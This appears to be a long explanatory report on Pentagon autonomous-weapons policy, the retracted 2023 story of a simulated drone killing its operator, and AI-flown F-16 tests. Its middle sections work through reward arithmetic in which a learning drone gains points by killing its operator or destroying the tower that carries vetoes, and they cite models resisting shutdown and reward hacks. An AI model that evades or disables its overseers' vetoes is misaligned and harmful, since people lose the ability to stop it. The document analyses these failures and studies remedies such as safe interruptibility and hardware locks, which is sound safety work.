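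The Pentagon widened the exemption in 2023. The 2012 text covered weapons that defended staffed bases or the crewed platforms that carried them. The current text also covers networked weapons located elsewhere and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. The second addition is hard to justify on the same grounds as the original exemption, because it doesn't require the attack to be fast or overwhelming and nobody is aboard the vehicle to save. An automatic gun on a robot boat could be exempt even if its supervisor had several minutes to decide and the approaching vessel had a crew.

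The service that owns the weapon initially classifies it. The directive calls for written documentation when a service concludes that a weapon is exempt, and the working group will advise a service on request. But nobody outside the department checks the classification.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2023 text made a waiver somewhat easier to obtain. The 2012 text listed two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs as the officials who could request one, joined by "and". The 2023 text lists four officials joined by "or", so a request from one is enough. It also drops the 2012 rule that a waiver could not cover the legal review. Dropping that rule may have little effect in practice, because a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews. A waiver does not remove the requirements to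 design for human judgement and to test.

### One drone, reviewed twice

Suppose the Army wants a small armed drone for attacking vehicles. The drone's software draws a box on the video feed around anything that looks like a tank, and the operator taps a box to order an attack. The drone flies home if the link fails before the tap, but continues to the tank the operator chose if the link fails afterwards.

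Jamming turns out to be heavy, so the Army proposes a second version. After ten seconds without a signal, this drone searches a five-kilometre square that a commander drew before launch. It attacks the first vehicle it classifies as a particular model of tank, and stops searching after 20 minutes if it finds none.

| Question in the flowchart | Consent mode only | Autonomous targeting when jammed |
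|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it for semi-autonomous use only? | Yes, semi-autonomous only | No |
| Is it supervised defence of a staffed base or crewed platform? | Does not arise | No, it hunts vehicles |
| Is it supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles? | Does not arise | No |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | Does not arise | No, it carries explosives |
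| Result | Ordinary acquisition route | Senior review before development and before fielding |

The consent-mode drone exits the flowchart immediately, even though its operator can no longer veto the strike if jamming starts after the tap. The directive allows this because a person selected the tank. The classification is the same even if the operator tapped the box in two seconds with forty more waiting.

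The second drone is autonomous because a model of tank is not a specific target group. The Army could not avoid review by promising to use consent mode most of the time, because the 2023 text expressly covers weapons that have both kinds of mode. It also could not avoid review by calling the new software a minor update to an existing weapon. The reviewers would have to verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the drone will stop when it reaches its area or time limit.

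They could then approve it. While the drone is jammed, it cannot obey an order to stop, so there is no chance of a successful veto, however alert the operator is. The officials could reasonably find that the commander had exercised an appropriate level of judgement by drawing the square and enabling the mode. Whether that is enough depends on what else might be in the square, and the directive leaves that decision to the officials.

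### No required veto rate and no public reviews

The example also shows why the official's description to NOTUS was wrong. If every autonomous weapon had a person in the loop for each attack, the second drone could not exist and most of the flowchart would have no purpose. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, as saying the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

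The directive does not require anyone to measure how often vetoes succeed. Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must verify that its interface, training and doctrine have been demonstrated to allow appropriate judgement. This is the closest the text comes to a test of the veto. A programme could meet the requirement with trials in which crews faced planted errors and refused 90 percent of them. It could also meet it with trials in which every target was real and a crew member pressed the stop button once to show that it worked. The directive requires one under secretary to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but these concern the performance of the autonomy, not of the person supervising it.

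Third, the directive does not require publication. In 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the department had waived the review for any that did. It was unclear from the statement which was true, and the difference matters to anyone assessing the safeguard.

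The Pentagon has since become less forthcoming. An official at a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023 would not comment on individual weapons, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions about how the department was carrying out the new reviews. Outsiders therefore can't establish how many reviews have taken place, let alone what an operator could do in the tests behind them. Secrecy about a weapon's capabilities has an obvious military reason, but it's harder to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing how many weapons the Pentagon reviewed or rejected in a year.

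### The argument over "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch mainly objects that neither version of the directive explains what an appropriate level of judgement is or who determines it. It would prefer a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", and on autonomous weapons that target people. It also noticed that the Pentagon removed several references to "control" in 2023. An official replied that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgement, and that it was "cleaner" to focus on judgement.

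The US government argues that the standard has to be flexible. In a 2018 paper for international talks, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it said that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. Phalanx supports this argument. Requiring a person to approve each shot would make the gun useless against the missiles it exists to stop, while the same rule might barely hinder a drone circling a village.

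The 2018 argument is convincing against a single rule for all weapons, but it does not rule out specific standards that vary by weapon. The Pentagon could require each programme to state beforehand how many seconds its operators will have and what share of planted errors they must catch, with different figures for Phalanx and the drone. Human Rights Watch's alternative has a similar weakness, because "meaningful" is no easier to measure than "appropriate". Its proposed ban on targeting people is clearer, and would change US policy, which permits such weapons with senior approval.

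Some of the group's other objections are weaker. It worried that a revised definition of "unintended engagement" would leave out harm to civilians near a legitimate target, but both versions include unacceptable collateral damage. It also questioned the change from "shall" to "will", but the Pentagon's style guide now forbids "shall".

US allies have chosen similarly flexible wording. British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which can mean either supervising the weapon live or setting its limits beforehand. Australia, in a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, described a "system of control" in which people exert influence at many stages, from legal review and design through training and rules of engagement to the attack itself. The Australian approach rightly recognises that a bad design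 can prevent a good operator from exercising control. It also makes responsibility harder to assign, since people at each stage can rely on those at the others. Neither country's wording requires a person to approve each attack or sets a success rate for vetoes.

### Where the directive stands in December 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), an order to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. Department rules had allowed a directive to stand for up to ten years. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions rather than starting again. By early December, three months after the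 deadline, no new version appeared to be public.

The order gives mixed signals about what a new version might contain. It calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and anyone who thinks the Pentagon buys weapons too slowly could easily count the senior review as one. It also requires testing, and AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". But it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which a person might do only after a wrong attack. The order doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

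A week after the order, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that began with an AI recommendation, which the current directive hardly covers. Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he also wanted Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law, as a Senate bill would partly do. Horowitz helped revise the directive he is defending, but his point about incentives is reasonable, since commanders don't want weapons that attack their own troops. Still, the Patriot's history shows that they may field a weapon without knowing how often it will do that.

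Congress requires the Pentagon to report on the directive. The defence act for 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it. The act for 2025 requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision of the act for 2026, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress of any use of the urgent-need exception. No waiver is publicly known. These duties give committee members a chance to ask questions, but they do not require the Pentagon to tell the public anything.

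The Pentagon is reorganising the forces that would use autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up its own component. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first operational capability. The memo's mission statement concerns building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and includes nothing on testing or human judgement.

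The new command would fit awkwardly into the directive. The 2023 text mostly separates the organisations that develop and test weapons from the combatant commands that use them, and Special Operations Command is the only combatant command it names among the developers. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying weapons. The directive's general rules would apply to it, as they do to every part of the department, but it would not clearly have the detailed duties to test weapons and certify operators' training unless the overdue revision adds it to the list of developers. Creating the command requires legislation. If Congress does not pass it, the memo's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate the authorities he already has.

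## The 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, four months after the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, a US Air Force colonel told a conference in London about a simulated drone that had killed its operator for refusing its attacks. The story had gone viral by 1 June, and he withdrew it the next day. No evidence has emerged that anybody ran the simulation. The idea still deserves attention because it describes software putting an end to an operator's refusals, a failure that the 2003 Patriot shootdowns did not involve, since their crews never refused an attack.

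### The talk and the headlines

Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton was well placed to know about such a test. He was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations and led the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a centre for testing drones and autonomy. He was speaking at a summit on future air combat held on 23 and 24 May by the Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body.

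Other outlets relied on an account by the Society's own journalists, Robinson and Bridgewater. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* covered a meeting with almost 70 speakers and put Hamilton near the end, under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, was already here. By their account, the drone was trained to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, "with the final go/no go given by the human", and was rewarded for destroying them. They quote Hamilton as saying that the operator sometimes told the drone to spare a site, "but it got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, he said, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

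Hamilton told the story in the past tense, as something his side had done ("We were training it in simulation"). He was arguing that nobody should talk about AI and autonomy without also talking about ethics.

According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), the story took off when snippets of the Society's report circulated on Twitter. The British broadcaster Channel 4, which checked the claim, found that a Vice News article with a headline beginning "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue" drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours on the evening of 1 June. The headlines from Vice, Insider and Fox News all mentioned a simulation, so they did not claim a real death. But some details changed as the story spread. Fox called the communications tower a "control tower", and a video on Instagram said the drone had "a mind of its own", as Tuquero (2023)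 recorded in PolitiFact's *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*.

### The corrections

On Friday 2 June, the Society added a note to its report. In the note, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said that the Air Force had never run the experiment, would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible, and had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also denied that the service had run any such simulation, and said that Hamilton's comments "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal".

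These statements agree on the main point, but the Air Force's explanation is poor. An anecdote is normally about something that happened, and context doesn't change the meaning of a passage in which Hamilton describes the training at length as something his own side did. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023) reports that the service later blamed "inaccurate reporting" when a trade outlet asked to interview him, but most of the inaccuracy was Hamilton's own.

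The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator…* raised a more serious doubt, that press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure, entirely virtual test at Eglin. Hamilton's statement mostly answers this doubt, since he led the operations group there. He had an obvious interest in ending the affair, but denying a test that his own staff could have revealed would have been reckless.

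The corrections came quickly but did not reach everyone. Task & Purpose added the Air Force's denial to its article on 2 June but kept the headline *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, which attributes the denied claim to the Air Force. A copy of the Society's report saved on Readwise, a service for saving articles, has no correction. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the quick retractions had helped but "the damage was done".

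### Checking the story against a test record

Even before the correction, the story contained very little of what an outsider needs to judge a test. Hamilton's "we" implied that the Air Force had run it. The correction attributed the thought experiment to someone outside the military, but the British fact-checking charity Full Fact could not establish who (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

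Hamilton did not name the drone or its software. At the time, the Air Force was testing AI-driven autonomy on F-16s with safety pilots aboard. According to The War Zone, it was also using uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie drones at Eglin in test programmes that included such work. The Society's report does not link the story to either aircraft. It is also unclear whether the imaginary drone was in consent mode or exception mode. A human "go/no go" suggests consent mode, but the drone supposedly destroyed the tower because the operator was using it to stop attacks, which suggests exception mode. The story does not specify at what stage of the engagement the operator could refuse, or how many seconds were available to do so.

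The story also includes no counts. The operator refused "at times", and it is unclear whether the drone killed the operator in one run, every run or some number in between. The difference matters a great deal because this kind of software learns over thousands of attempts. Nobody has produced a report, a log or any code.

A conference summary can't include all of this, so the gaps alone didn't prove the story false, but they were a good reason to ask questions before printing it. Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, told DefenseScoop that his first instinct was to wonder "what actually happened?" The experts interviewed for BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* were also very sceptical before Hamilton clarified his remarks.

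PolitiFact rated the claim false, while Channel 4 and Full Fact concluded only that there was no evidence for it, because outsiders cannot see every simulation the US military has run. The cautious wording is better, though the only source for the test has retracted the claim and the test very probably never took place.

Some of the Pentagon's defenders then overstated their case. Michael Horowitz, whose office had led the revision of Directive 3000.09, called the thought experiment an example of the department "taking safety seriously", although Hamilton had just attributed it to people outside the military. Shanahan said the directive's review process "would have caught anything like this". That review takes place before formal development and again before fielding, so it would not have stopped anyone from running a simulation.

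### How many points a veto costs the drone

Hamilton stood by his claim that the outcome was plausible, which can be tested with simple arithmetic. His story involves reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. A program awards points for results, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. This process can go wrong even if the drone has no resentment or wish to survive.

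In an invented example, a drone earns 10 points for each of 20 missile sites it destroys, and its operator vetoes 30 percent of the attacks. If the drone obeys, it destroys 14 sites and earns 140 points. If it kills the operator at the start and nothing else changes, it destroys all 20 and earns 200. A 100-point penalty for killing the operator cuts that to 100, so obeying earns more. But if the drone destroys the communications tower instead, it avoids the penalty and earns 200.

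This holds only in exception mode. In consent mode, the drone needs a yes, and a dead operator cannot give one.

| What the drone does | Points in exception mode | Points in consent mode |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every veto | 140 | 140 |
| Kills the operator, no penalty | 200 | 0 |
| Kills the operator, penalty of 100 | 100 | −100 |
| Destroys the communications tower | 200 | 0 |

The story as told is doubtful even as a thought experiment, because if the human really gave the final go-ahead, killing that human would have left the drone unable to earn any points. The War Zone noticed this problem and asked whether the software could rewrite its own parameters, a remarkable ability that Hamilton never mentioned.

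The story would also work with a more ordinary design, in which a drone needs consent while its radio link is up but chooses targets itself once the link fails. Makers might design a drone this way because they expect jamming. The consent-mode column would then apply only until the tower is destroyed. The drone would earn 140 points with the link and 200 without it, so if it were still learning, it would have an incentive to lose the link. The Pentagon's 2012 rule on lost links, which the 2023 directive dropped, would have removed this incentive in a semi-autonomous drone.

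Consent mode has its own weakness, because the drone earns more points when the operator approves more sites. If the software decides which images the operator sees, training may lead it to show the images that win approval. If the operator approves all 20 sites, the drone can earn 200 points without attacking the operator. An organisation can get a similar result by hurrying its reviewers, which critics say happened in the twenty-second reviews of targets from Israel's Lavender system.

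Penalties are also an unreliable fix in exception mode. The drone's gain from removing the veto is the number of sites times the points per site times the share vetoed, here 20 × 10 × 0.3 = 60. A penalty of 100 exceeds that, but with 40 sites the gain is 120, so killing the operator would again raise the drone's score. A designer who tested the drone only on small missions would miss this. A penalty for destroying the tower would have the same flaw, and it would not cover a drone that flew behind a hill where the radio signal could not reach it.

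### What else the story assumes

The drone has to earn 10 points for destroying a site even after the operator has vetoed it. That would be a strange way to set the reward. Deducting points for disobedience is the obvious correction, but the drone could avoid the penalty by destroying the tower first. Suppose it loses 20 points for each vetoed site it attacks. Defying all six vetoes then earns it 140 − 120 = 20 points, far less than obeying. If it destroys the tower before any veto arrives, no penalty applies and it still gets 200.

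The designer can close this gap by deducting points for attacking a site that the operator should refuse, whether or not a refusal reaches the drone. This is easy in a simulation, because the designer decides which sites are legitimate. A drone that attacks everything then earns 20 points with or without the tower. However, the designer can only penalize mistakes that somebody has anticipated, and a human veto exists largely to catch the others.

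The drone must also be able to affect the veto. If vetoes arrive as an input from outside the simulated world, nothing the drone does can interrupt them. To make interruption possible, a programmer has to give the operator a location in the simulator, make the operator and the tower destructible, and write the rule that vetoes stop when either is gone. A programmer who built all of that would probably be looking for this behaviour. The BBC mentions a similar suspicion on social media, that any such experiment was more likely to be a planned scenario than machine learning.

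Finally, the software has to learn that removing the veto raises its score. Early in training, it would have to attack its own operator more or less by chance, then collect enough extra points for the training to reinforce the attack. The War Zone asked why the designers would only deduct points for this when they could have blocked all attacks on friendly positions, for instance with a geofence, a boundary that the software cannot cross. The attack also has to succeed often enough. If a failed attack ended the mission with no points, attacking would raise the expected score only when the chance of success was above 70 percent, since 0.7 × 200 = 140.

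When the assumptions do hold, the effect is well established. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) deliberately produced it in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their simulated robot crosses a small warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point for every step. The direct route passes through a square where, half the time, an interruption holds the robot in place until the run ends at 100 steps. The robot can instead take a longer route over a button that disables the interruption. If the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12, the direct route earns 42 points or loses 100, an average of −29, while the detour always earns 38. Maximising points therefore means pressing the button. The researchers scored safety separately, on a measure hidden from the software. In tests of this type, two standard learning algorithms earned many points but scored badly on safety, as the researchers had expected,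 because the points did not reward safe behaviour.

Scharre's example is a program that learned to play Tetris and avoided losing by pausing the game just before it lost. He told DefenseScoop that surprises like this usually come from software following its instructions literally or finding "hacks" in the reward, and rarely from a machine that understands its situation and turns on its controller. Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that some trained language models sometimes resist being stopped, but the tests were artificial and the models were not running on weapons.

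Hamilton was right that the outcome is plausible for a particular kind of design, but wrong that there was no need to run the experiment. Arithmetic can identify the behaviour that would earn the most points, but only a simulation can show whether training finds it, how often, and after how many attempts. Such a simulation would need few resources. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the incident "couldn't have happened" as described, which is probably true of the consent-mode version but too strong a claim about the other versions.

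### Paying the drone for vetoes

One remedy is to compensate the drone for the points it loses when the operator says no. With 10 points for each veto, obeying earns 140 + 60 = 200. Destroying the tower also earns 200, so it offers no advantage in training. Armstrong proposed such "compensatory rewards" in 2015, as *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) notes.

The award for each veto has to be exactly 10 points. At 5 points, obeying earns only 170, and the drone again has a reason to attack the communications tower. At 12 points, obeying earns 212, and the drone does best by provoking as many vetoes as it can. Even an award of 10 points rewards false alarms, because a drone that reports a water tower as a missile site collects the points when the operator refuses the strike. A drone that earns the same with or without the veto also has no reason to keep the veto working.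 It might destroy the communications tower by accident, or because the tower was in the way.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong wanted to stop the software from learning anything from interruptions. They imagine a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying them in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. A trip outside is therefore worth about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather it went out. They call a learning system safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

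They get this result by having an interruption temporarily take over the robot's actions, without changing its rewards or surroundings. Whether that is enough depends on the learning algorithm. Consider a drone on its way to a site. Firing would earn it 10 points, but 30 percent of the time the operator forces it to turn away, and it earns nothing. An algorithm called Sarsa updates its estimates from the action the drone actually took next, forced or not, so it learns to value the approach at 7 points. Another algorithm, Q-learning, uses the best action available next, even if the drone didn't take it, so it still values the approach at 10.

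If destroying the communications tower first loses one point for delay but guarantees the shot, that plan is worth 9. The drone trained with Sarsa attacks the tower because 9 is more than 7, while the drone trained with Q-learning ignores it. Orseau and Armstrong proved a general version of this result. They also showed that a small change to Sarsa, making it disregard forced actions when it updates, removes the problem.

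For weapons, the most awkward limit is that the proofs require a stop order to sometimes have no effect during training, because the software has to keep exploring in order to learn. The chance that the order works rises towards certainty over time, but slowly. On one of the schedules in the paper, with its constant at the highest value allowed, about one stop order in 14 would still fail after a million steps. A smaller constant means fewer failures but slower learning. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) also points out that the method depends on a slow enough schedule. It proposes instead that when somebody presses the button, the software moves into a simulated world where it seems to carry on with its task and earn rewards. This works only as long as the software can't tell the simulated world from the real one.

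Ignoring one stop order in 14 is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable in an armed drone. The problem disappears if the drone stops learning before anybody arms it. Its makers can train it without vetoes, freeze its software and then add the stop function, so it never learns that vetoes lower its score. Orseau and Armstrong make the same point, and were mainly concerned with systems that keep learning in use. They also left open whether their approach works for all algorithms, and were unsure about policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly without first estimating the value of each action.

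A deeper limit of safe interruptibility is that it assumes the designer has written a correct reward. An operator vetoes an attack because the drone has made a mistake, but a safely interruptible drone doesn't learn from the veto. It will propose attacking the same friendly radar again, and the operator will have to notice and refuse again.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, treat a veto as information. Their robot is trying to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. The human knows what the action is really worth. Call that value U, with zero for being switched off. If the human allows the action whenever U is positive, the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is

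Δ = (expected value of waiting) − (the larger of the expected value of U and zero)

Suppose that 70 percent of the sites a drone finds are enemy sites and 30 percent are friendly. Attacking an enemy site is worth 10 to the drone's commander, and attacking a friendly one is worth −10. Attacking without asking is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. Waiting for the operator is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the operator allows the good attacks and stops the bad ones. So Δ is 7 − 4 = 3, and the drone does better by keeping its operator.

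The result no longer holds if the robot treats the human as a source of random interference. In Hamilton's story, each site is worth 10 points to the drone whatever the operator thinks, and the drone treats a veto as a random event that happens 30 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth 7 points and attacking is worth 10. The operator makes the same vetoes as before, but the drone no longer takes them as evidence that the attack was wrong.

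The drone's incentive to wait for approval depends on how good the operator is. Suppose the operator stops 90 percent of attacks on friendly sites but also refuses half of the good attacks. Waiting is now worth 3.5 − 0.3 = 3.2 points, less than the 4 points for attacking without asking, so the drone does better without its operator. Such a cautious operator is safe from the drone only if its designers set a large enough penalty for mistakes. If hitting a friendly site loses 50 points instead of 10, waiting is worth 2 points and attacking without asking loses 8, so the drone waits.

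Certainty is the other danger. If the drone is certain that a site is hostile, a perfect operator adds nothing, and one who wrongly refuses 10 percent of the time cuts the value from 10 to 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see nothing wrong with this in some cases, such as a self-driving car that gives a toddler no off switch on the way to nursery. But a weapon can be certain and wrong, as the Patriot was about the Tornado. If it deferred only when unsure, it would leave people out of the cases where they are most needed.

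Later work relaxed some of the game's assumptions. The original calculations for fallible humans assumed a bell curve for the robot's beliefs and a particular formula for human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the robot will do for any pattern of belief and error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases in which the players do not see everything. This is usual with weapons, since a drone's sensors may detect something that the operator cannot see. The basic game also assumes that waiting does no harm, but every second of delay adds to the danger for a crew defending a ship against a missile.

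The biggest difficulty is building such a machine. The drone in Hamilton's story had a fixed score, and nobody has a formula for a commander's values to replace it. The game describes the incentives of a robot that already has the right goal and the right degree of uncertainty.

### A lock on the trigger

The other remedies change what the software learns, but engineers can also limit what it is able to do. Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer at the University of the West of England, told the BBC that aircraft designers "always" include a second computer, programmed by traditional methods, which can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange. For a weapon, this could be a separate circuit that keeps the firing mechanism disconnected until it receives a coded approval from the operator. The learned software could not access the code or reprogram the circuit. A drone that killed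 its operator would then be unable to fire and would score no points, as in the consent-mode column of the table.

The circuit must block the drone from firing unless it receives a signal. If it instead allows firing until it receives a signal to stop, destroying the tower defeats it, and the drone is back in exception mode. The lock must also cover more than the missiles, because a drone that cannot fire can still fly into a tower. The War Zone suggested a remote kill switch on an isolated circuit, or a way to shut off the weapons, engine or sensors directly. A kill switch worked by radio would also fail if the tower were destroyed, unless losing the link triggered it.

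The lock is the easiest of these remedies to check, since testers can repeatedly cut the link and count how often the weapon fires. But it only ensures that the system obeys the operator. An operator who trusts misleading information will unlock the weapon for the wrong target, and software trained to win approvals may supply such information. A lock that requires the operator's approval also disarms the drone whenever the enemy jams the link, which is when armies most want a drone that can choose its own targets.

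## AI-flown F-16 tests with safety pilots aboard

The US Air Force has flown a fighter jet that combines learned software with a separate safety system that can disconnect the software. The jet, the X-62A, is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to imitate other aircraft. In December 2022, AI programs began flying it for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit with a switch for taking control, which they never used during the mock dogfights of September 2023.

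### From simulated to real dogfights

ACE's programs first fought in computer simulations. In August 2020, software from a small company called Heron Systems beat an F-16 pilot with more than 2,000 flying hours five fights to none, according to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The software had an advantage because it did not have to follow the safety rules for practice fights, such as staying at least 500 feet apart. In earlier rounds against other programs, it flew straight at its opponents and sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision, the Center for Public Integrity reported.

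Simulated collisions do no damage, so the team had to make the software more cautious before flying it. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*) that the simulations had also lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane". The team added those rules before the live flights.

The X-62A worked up to its dogfights against a human-flown F-16 in stages, starting with defensive manoeuvres, then attacks, and finally nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that is their closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second. A safety pilot therefore had to judge well before the closest point whether the AI would turn away.

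### How the override works

Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said in 2024 that there was no civil or military route to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems. *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, from The War Zone (TWZ), quotes him as attributing this to the difficulty of understanding and verifying machine learning. The engineers therefore put the unproven software inside a system they already trusted. The AI sends its commands to what a Lockheed Martin engineer called a "sandbox" in the flight controls, as if it were flying a simulated aircraft. The original flight control computer keeps running at the same time, according to Calspan, a contractor that supports the X-62A.

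The main protection is a set of automatic "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. According to The Air Current, when the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called this "disconcerting", because for a moment things still seem to be getting worse. He trusted the trips enough to rate every flight "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than flying an ordinary F-16.

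The safety pilot also has a switch that disengages the AI independently, for mistakes that break no numerical limit, such as a turn the airframe can handle but that leads towards the other aircraft. Finally, the AI was supposed to follow the training rules, which had not applied to Heron's program.

The trips also made the testing faster. The Air Force Research Laboratory says its team could fly an AI program, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours.

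### What officials published and withheld

The Air Force release *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights, changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, and no use of the safety switch during the dogfights. Hefron added that pilots had not needed to take control in the flights leading up to the dogfights. Valpiani said the AI had not violated the training rules.

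The number of flights is slightly uncertain. DefenseScoop (2024) dates the 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, which suggests that they include the dogfights, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 took place before the dogfights began.

Officials cited "national security" in declining to say who won the dogfights, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron argued that the question missed the nuance of the testing. He had a point, because an AI can lose a dogfight while flying safely or win one by nearly causing a collision. By May 2024, some versions of the AI were beating human pilots, according to PBS News Hour's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic ride*.

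The Air Force's release also omits the numbers of dogfights and safety trips, which matter more for judging the override. The statement that no pilot activated the switch would be true even if the trips had disconnected the AI ten times in one flight.

### What zero interventions can show

Suppose that every flight has the same chance p of requiring the pilot to intervene, and that the flights are independent. The chance of n flights without an intervention is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

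(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Flights without an intervention | Rule of thumb, 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150% | 78% |
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 21 | 14% | 13% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Twenty-one flights without an intervention are therefore consistent with an AI that needs a safety pilot to intervene about once every seven or eight flights. The true rate may be far lower, but ruling out a rate of one in a hundred or higher would take about 300 flights without an intervention.

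The calculation is also too optimistic, because the team reprogrammed the AI almost daily. If only three of the flights used the final version, the bound for that version is 63 percent. Later versions were presumably better than earlier ones, so the earlier flights provide some evidence about the final version, but new code can also introduce faults. Counting individual dogfights would increase the sample size, but fights flown on the same day with the same software are not independent.

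A more basic problem is that p measures how often the AI needs a veto, not how reliably the veto works. Nobody used the switch in the dogfights, so a switch that always failed would fit the published results as well as one that always worked. The flight that Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, took in May 2024 also provided no evidence about the override, because according to the U.S. Air Force, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

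The absence of interventions could also mean that the pilots missed mistakes. Missed mistakes are less worrying in flying than in targeting, because a serious flying error would probably have set off a safety trip or caused a collision. Test pilots had also been flying with the trips for over two decades, so the Air Force has much more evidence about them than these flights provide.

A better test would be to load an AI program built to make an unannounced mistake within the safety limits, have it fight a virtual opponent at a safe altitude, and time how long the pilot takes to disengage it. The X-62A is well suited to this because its automatic safety trips would catch many of the mistakes that the pilot missed.

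### A safeguard that pilots tried to defeat

The Test Pilot School has run this type of experiment on a different safeguard. In September 2024, it flew Guardrails, software that keeps an aircraft within set limits. Its developers, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), describe it in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. The roles were reversed, with the software supervising a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits.

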